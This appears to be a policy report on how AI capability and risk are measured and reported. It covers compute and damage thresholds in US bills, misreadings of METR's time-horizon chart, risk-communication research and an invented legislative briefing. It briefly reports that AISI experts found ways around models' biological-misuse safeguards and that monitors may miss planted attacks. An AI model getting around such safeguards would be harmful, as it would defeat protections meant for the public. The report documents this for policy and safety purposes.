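### Why do 10²⁶ and $1 billion keep coming back?

The figure of 10²⁶ operations appeared in the US executive order of October 2023, in California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025. The $1 billion damage figure appeared in the RAISE Act, in SB 53 and in Anthropic's draft federal bill. These exact repeats are more likely to be deliberate copies than a result of anchoring, because people in anchoring experiments rarely repeat the anchor exactly. For example, people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 65 gave a median estimate of 45.

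There is good evidence that New York's drafters copied figures from California's SB 1047, which inspired the RAISE Act according to the Future of Privacy Forum. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it, set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. Those are 10 and 30 percent of $100 million, which was the minimum training cost in SB 1047 and the minimum spending on compute in the RAISE Act. The drafters seem to have applied California's percentages to the cheapest model that SB 1047 would have covered.

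Copying can be a convenience for drafters or a deliberate attempt to make laws match. Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York later changed its own bill, which had already passed, to use California's revenue test and casualty figure, but kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. New York's officials therefore chose which figures to match, and drafting convenience alone can't explain the changes. Anthropic has said that it took the damage threshold in its draft from California law.

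The effect of lobbying is harder to judge. A company that would rather have no law may still prefer a familiar number, because it already knows which of its models the number covers. California's legislators changed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, so lobbying clearly influenced the bill, but that doesn't establish that anyone lobbied for 10²⁶ or $1 billion.

Lawmakers could also have agreed on 10²⁶ because it was the right threshold. But almost two years passed between the executive order and SB 53. At the growth rates given earlier, a threshold meant to stay at the same ratio to the largest training runs should have risen about 22-fold in that time, to roughly 2 × 10²⁷, while one meant to catch the same level of ability should have fallen about sevenfold, to 1.4 × 10²⁵. The best defense of keeping 10²⁶ is that the executive order had set it above the training runs of the time. Only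 two models were known to have passed it by April 2025, so it still singled out the leading models.

Some repetition may be coincidence, because lawmakers like round numbers. If two legislatures each picked at random from 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, they would agree a third of the time. For example, $500 million is an amount of damage in SB 1047 and a company's revenue in SB 53, with no obvious connection between the two.

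Lawmakers and companies have departed from earlier numbers, which is evidence against a strong form of anchoring. The damage threshold doubled between SB 1047 and SB 53, and California halved its casualty threshold within a few months. The EU adopted a compute threshold of 10²⁵ in 2024, although the American order had already used 10²⁶. Anthropic's draft kept California's damage figures but lowered the compute threshold tenfold. Earlier numbers may still have a weaker influence, since doubling or halving a figure is a small adjustment when nobody has calculated what it should be.

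Researchers would need different evidence to test each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Drafters who start from different numbers choose different thresholds, even when they know the starting number is arbitrary |
| Deliberate harmonization | Memos or testimony about matching other laws; figures that change soon after another state's do |
| Lobbying for a known number | Letters or meeting notes in which companies ask for the number before it appears in a draft |
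| Drafting convenience | Identical wording around the number, including in clauses unrelated to it |
| Agreement on the merits | A calculation that came before the number, and revisions when its inputs change |

An experiment could separate two of these explanations. Researchers could give legislative staff the same evidence and a template bill with a threshold of either 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, telling some that the number came from another state's law and others that a computer had picked it. If the number influenced only the staff who thought it came from law, they were probably trying to harmonize with that state. If it influenced both groups, anchoring would be the better explanation.

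The evidence so far suggests that the numbers recur mostly because drafters copied them from earlier bills, partly for consistency. Anchoring may help explain why so few people asked where the numbers came from.

### The graph that people misread

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's chart. Many readers take a figure like this to mean the model can work alone for almost five hours. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors listed this first among the misunderstandings he wanted to correct. He wrote that models' time horizons are "the amount of serial human labor they can replace with a 50% success rate" (METR, 2026).

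The mistake could lead a manager to supervise an AI agent badly. Suppose she checks on an agent every five hours because she thinks it can work alone for that long. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, it could attempt 25 hours' worth of human work before the first check, including tasks far longer than it can reliably do. An agent can also run for days on easy work without having a long horizon. METR explains in its FAQ that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task.

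The author also warned readers not to treat the number as precise. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Horizons also vary by type of work. On tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon on such tasks would be between three and seven minutes.

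A 50 percent success rate is also too low for many jobs. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. To measure a 99 percent horizon, METR would need about 300 varied tasks of each length, but its whole set has 228. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate, because failures on longer tasks may take people more time to fix.

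Another misreading is to treat the hours as a quantity of ability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extrapolates from a seven-month doubling time, the same as METR's, and predicts that AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4's time horizon as 4 minutes. If the prediction refers to time horizons, 5,000 times 4 minutes is about 333 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. A model that could complete eight-week projects with a 50% success rate would be extraordinary, but "5000 times more capable" doesn't describe what it could do.

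The author has more confidence in the trend, a doubling every six or seven months in the original data, than in any one model's score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to contrived tasks and to a small, biased sample of human testers, and sees the chart's popularity as a sign that flawed research can win over even experts if it looks rigorous. The criticism of the sample is fair when applied to the exact number of hours, but it weakens the trend less, because an error that affects every model equally leaves the growth rate unchanged.

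The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes METR's chart as a Rorschach test. Optimists see evidence that human-level AI is close, people worried about safety see signs of approaching disaster, and chief executives have changed their companies' strategies because of it. The chart does not measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover, and METR's staff have publicly tried to correct claims that it does. The writer Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, on the many ways people read too much into the chart. The caveats were available from the start, but people remember a number of hours more easily than the explanation that comes with it.

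### Who gains from each unit?

Developers benefit from comparisons with experts, because customers will pay for an expert. Stanford HAI, a research institute, warns in a guide for policymakers that companies test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then make sweeping claims about abilities such as reasoning. In risk reports, the same developers have a reason to prefer uplift, which measures how much a model adds to what people can find online, because even a brilliant model may add little. Both figures can be accurate, as they were for Mythos Preview. It easily beat experts on a virology test, but its value to people with basic training was uncertain.

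Claims of expertise can also create legal risk for a developer. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that advertises its model as expert-level in biology gives officials an obvious reason to ask whether the model could also help with such weapons.

Campaigners can get headlines with casualty figures, as the reaction to Anthropic's draft bill showed, but citing deaths may not be the best way to gain public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and pick the most and least compelling of each four. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last.

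Trippenbach and colleagues openly aim to create public demand for regulation. They regard extinction as a real danger, but recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and relationships. The survey measured which messages people preferred, so it can't show whether anyone would call a legislator. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the issue with political action.

The consultancy Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a similar order after focus groups in July and August. Its preferred message starts with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then turns to the attack on Hugging Face, and mentions future catastrophes last. If campaigners follow this advice, they will win support by citing harms that the main yardsticks in frontier AI laws don't measure. For example, a voter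 worried about her son's chatbot may end up supporting a law about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Opponents of regulation prefer to count the small firms a law would affect. David Sacks raised that concern when he objected to a compute threshold of 10²⁵, and he also gave a high estimate of the compute behind leading models, which made the threshold look very low. Anthropic disclosed that most of its models used less than 10²⁶, which made the 10²⁵ threshold look reasonable. Each side chose a comparison that helped its case, although Anthropic expected a threshold of 10²⁵ to cover more of its own models than one of 10²⁶.

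### Do thresholds change what developers do?

A law can change what companies publish by requiring disclosure, but the effect is easy to exaggerate. Anthropic published its first safety policy two years before SB 53 became law, and other developers had followed, so many of the frameworks the law requires would have existed anyway. A law's effect is clearer when a company discloses something it had decided to leave out. OpenAI did this when the EU's code required it to cover harmful manipulation, after it had dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework. That is good evidence for the effect of a required list of risks, but little evidence for the effect of a compute threshold, because the list would have worked the same way at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

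The damage figures have had a narrower effect. California's law led Anthropic to use thresholds close to the state's when it defines catastrophic risk for regulators, but the company does not use them in the voluntary policy that guides its own decisions.

There is even less evidence that thresholds change what companies build. SB 53 gives them little reason to shrink a training run, because a run above 10²⁶ operations costs far more than the report it triggers. SB 1047 would have given them more reason, since it imposed duties before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely. Most recent Claude models are below 10²⁶, but Anthropic credits better algorithms and has asked for a lower threshold, so this doesn't show that the company was avoiding the threshold.

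If developers were avoiding the law, an unusual number of models would have training compute just below 10²⁶ operations. Economists look for the same pattern to test whether people keep their reported income just below a tax threshold. Outsiders can't yet run this test on AI models. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model it put at 9 × 10²⁵ could easily have used 4 × 10²⁵ or 2 × 10²⁶. Only the developers' own figures could show whether models cluster below the threshold, and most developers keep those figures secret.

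## How can capability and risk be reported so that lawmakers can use the figures?

Medical researchers have spent years testing ways to explain benefits and risks to people with no training in statistics. One result is the *drug facts box*, a one-page table that Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin created. It lists what happened to people who took a drug beside what happened to people who didn't. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces the box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The box shows that the drug made no meaningful difference to memory or reasoning in its two main trials, and it shows how often the drug caused brain swelling or bleeding.

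### Formats that researchers have tested

Schwartz and Woloshin tested the facts box in two randomized trials published in 2009. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, reports that 231 people compared heartburn drugs and 219 compared heart drugs. Some saw advertisements with the usual summary, while others saw the same advertisements with a facts box.

In the heart trial, 72 percent of people with the box correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9 percent of those without it. Dartmouth Medicine reports that 65 percent of those without it overestimated the benefit at least tenfold. The box also helped people choose a better drug.

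The two groups had different information, however, so the trials can't show whether the table itself helped. *Risk communication in tables versus text* makes this criticism of most earlier studies. Its own trial gave 2,305 people in Britain the same facts in either a table or text. People who read the table understood more (d = 0.39) and remembered slightly more six weeks later (d = 0.12), but both groups made similar treatment decisions. Much of the benefit in the earlier trials probably came from printing the numbers at all.

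Woloshin and Schwartz later tested ways of writing those numbers on 2,944 American adults. People did worst when the denominator varied among 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and best with plain percentages, though the averages were close (13.1 and 13.8 correct answers out of 18). On one question about the difference between two groups, 72 percent answered correctly with percentages and 43 percent with figures per 1,000. An uplift report should therefore use "0.5 percent without the model and 3 percent with it" instead of "1 in 200" and "3 in 100".

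The best-tested way to keep readers from misinterpreting words such as "very likely" is to print the numerical range in the same sentence. In the 2009 climate experiment by Budescu, Broomell and Por, some readers could look up the panel's definitions in a table, while others read phrases such as "very likely (greater than 90 percent)". Printing the range in the text brought readers' estimates closer to the intended meaning, whatever their views on climate change. Budescu and other colleagues later found the same pattern in 24 countries. An AI developer willing to commit to a number could likewise write "very low (less than 1 in 10,000 a year)".

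None of these experiments involved legislators reading about AI, but a government could easily run one that did. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* randomly assigned people to see the same facts about antibiotics for bronchitis as frequencies, percentages or bar charts, then tested what they understood. An agency could do the same with legislative staff and two drafts of an AI briefing.

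### What governments read now

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest official summary of AI capability and risk. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations guided its writing. It uses training compute, time horizons and comparisons with human experts as yardsticks, and makes no policy recommendations.

Its opening summary says AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A technical supplement gives 2.5 hours. Both figures are right, because the first is for tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time and the second is for tasks they complete 50 percent of the time. But a minister who read only the summary and an adviser who read only the supplement would have estimates that differ by a factor of five.

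The report also gives two projections for how much training compute will grow by 2030, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold. At fivefold growth a year, compute grows 125-fold in three years and 3,125-fold in five, so the projections probably cover different periods. Printing the start and end dates beside each would have prevented the confusion.

The OECD developed four scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible but give no probabilities, so a reader might assume that each has a 25 percent chance.

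The report was also soon out of date. It used evidence from before December 2025 and came out in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that same month, had a measured time horizon of almost 12 hours, nearly five times the report's figure.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models itself. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which a UK government factsheet (2025) describes as a summary "designed to cut through hype and misinformation". The report gives its results mostly as task lengths, uplift and comparisons with experts.

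AISI reported that models exceed PhD-level experts by "up to 60%" on chemistry and biology questions. The experts averaged 38 percent in biology, so a score 60 percent higher is about 61 percent, but a reader might think the models scored 60 percentage points higher, or 98 percent. The experts also weren't all PhDs, as the baseline group could include equivalent professionals, such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy.

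AISI's uplift figure is even easier to misread. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the *odds* of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20 percent of the internet group succeeded, 4.7 times the odds means that 54 percent of the model group did, or 2.7 times the rate. If 50 percent of the internet group succeeded, it means that 82 percent of the model group did, or 1.6 times the rate. The report gives the odds ratio without the two success rates, so readers can't tell how much the model raised the chance of success.

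AISI found in 2026 that letting agents use more computation during tests changes both their measured ability and how fast frontier models seem to improve. A trend line therefore needs a note on how much computation each model could use.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, compares AI with human abilities rather than using technical units. Its AI Capability Indicators, released as a trial version in June 2025, rate AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and vision. Each ability has five levels, and the OECD briefly describes what systems at each level can do. Level 5 means full human capacity, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators*.

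The OECD's five-level scale suits readers who don't know what a benchmark is, but they may wrongly do arithmetic with the level numbers. A system at level 3 isn't 60 percent as capable as a person, and moving from level 4 to 5 may be far harder than moving from 1 to 2. The OECD also acknowledges that good tests for the advanced levels are often missing, so ratings at those levels depend more on judgment.

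OECD (2026) also compares these ratings with what different occupations require. The total gap between the two is smallest for office and administrative support, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. The OECD says the comparison isn't a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and what employers choose to do. Without that caveat, a labor minister could easily mistake it for a list of the jobs that will disappear first.

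### What nuclear regulators can say that AI regulators can't

None of the three official reports compares the risk from AI with a stated acceptable level. American nuclear regulators have had such levels since 1986, but took decades to develop them. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says that no method for calculating the risk of ordinary power reactors existed until 1975. Before then, officials imagined severe accidents and made cautious assumptions about the consequences. In 1976 an advisory committee proposed that an accident as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

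Under the 1986 policy, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the limit is 5 in 10 million. A similar limit covers cancer. In 1990 the NRC also endorsed a benchmark that a reactor's chance of severe core damage should be less than 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. A hundred reactors that just met this benchmark would together average one such accident a century.

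Nobody can observe a rate that low directly, so engineers calculate it from more common failures. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators fail 1 time in 100, and its last line of cooling fails 1 time in 10. The yearly chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

AI lacks the data and expert agreement that this calculation needs. Engineers can count generator failures because they happen often enough, but AI developers have no long, shared record of incidents and near misses. Nuclear engineers also broadly agree on which sequences of failures can damage a core, while AI experts still argue about how a catastrophe would begin.

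AI systems also change much faster than a reactor's cooling system, so old failure rates don't stay useful for long. AISI tested the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a reliable way around one model's protection against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the other. Safeguards can also become easier to defeat when someone posts a trick online.

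Even the NRC uses its numbers cautiously. In 1990 it decided that the calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, and used the goals mainly to judge whether its rules as a whole were strict enough. A new licensing rule, Part 53, still has no single definition of "safe enough", according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*, 2026).

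AI regulators could still copy the early steps. They could collect failure rates for the parts they can observe, such as how often monitors miss a planted attack, and state an acceptable rate before seeing a company's results.

### A briefing on an invented model

Suppose a state must decide whether to require outside testing of a new model, Heron, before its release. The middle column below is a short briefing for legislators, and the right-hand column shows how a hurried aide might shorten it. All the figures and models are invented.

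| Measure | Briefing | Careless version |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. The true total is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶. | "Heron is below the 10²⁶ threshold." |
| Comparison model | In tests on December 1, 2026, Heron matched the leading model of March 2026 overall and the leading model of September 2026 on hacking. Testers turned off all three models' safeguards. | "Heron is nine months behind." |
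| Human baseline | Heron answered 62 percent of 150 virology questions correctly. Twenty virologists with PhDs, web access and 30 minutes per question averaged 41 percent (95% interval 34 to 48). | "Heron is 50 percent better than expert virologists." |
| Uplift | Science graduates tried to write a workable plan for a harmless laboratory task. With only the internet, 24 of 400 succeeded (6 percent). With Heron as well, 48 of 400 did (12 percent). That is 6 more per 100 people (interval 2 to 10), or twice as many (interval 1.25 to 3.2 times). | "Heron doubles the risk of a biological attack." |
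| Damage scenario | An attack that stopped payments to 300 hospitals for 10 days, at $400,000 per hospital per day, would cost $1.2 billion. Halving or doubling both the hospitals and the days gives $300 million to $4.8 billion. Experts think such an attack is unlikely next year (1 to 5 percent) without Heron. Nobody has estimated how much Heron would add. | "Heron could cause $4.8 billion in damage." |

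The careless line on compute presents an estimate as a legal conclusion. If the stated range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true total, and the errors are lognormal, there is about a one-in-five chance that Heron's total is above 10²⁶. Legislators should ask for the developer's own records before relying on that line.

"Nine months behind" leaves out the result that matters most to a security agency, which is that Heron is only three months behind on hacking. Without a date, the phrase will also soon be wrong, because next summer Heron will still match the same two models but the leading models will have improved.

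The claim about virologists comes from dividing 62% by 41%, the two scores on a single exam. It generalizes from a lead of 21 percentage points on that exam to a whole profession, but nobody tested whether Heron can do a virologist's job.

The careless uplift line treats a written plan as an attack, but most of what an attacker needs, such as materials and practical skill, wasn't part of the trial. An aide who wanted to play down the result could mislead just as badly by writing "only 6 more people in 100", which sounds harmless but leaves out how many people will try. Giving both success rates makes it easier to spot when someone is exaggerating or playing down the result.

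The damage line gives the highest figure, omits its probability and attributes the attack to Heron, though criminals might carry it out without Heron. Readers who doubt the $1.2 billion estimate in the full briefing can recalculate it with a different number of hospitals or days.

### Do more figures help?

The briefing has several times as many numbers as the careless version, and extra figures can do harm. Ellen Peters and colleagues found in 2007 that people comparing hospitals understood more and chose better when they saw only the most relevant measures. The facts box is also a selection, since it replaces pages of small print with one table. The trials therefore support giving people a few well-chosen numbers, with test methods and secondary results in an appendix.

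Delay is harder to study. *Risk communication in tables versus text* notes that people who take longer over a decision seem to make better ones, but that evidence concerns individuals reading for a few extra minutes, while a legislature can delay a decision by a year. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose ineffective rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. Wide ranges also give opponents of a rule an excuse to ask for another study.

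The briefing can reduce this problem by stating the decision, its deadline and which results would change it. If outside testing of Heron would take two weeks, it is probably worth requiring even if the model helps 2 more people in 100 rather than 10, so there is no reason to wait for a larger trial. A permanent ban might be justified at 10 but not at 2, so a larger trial could change that decision.
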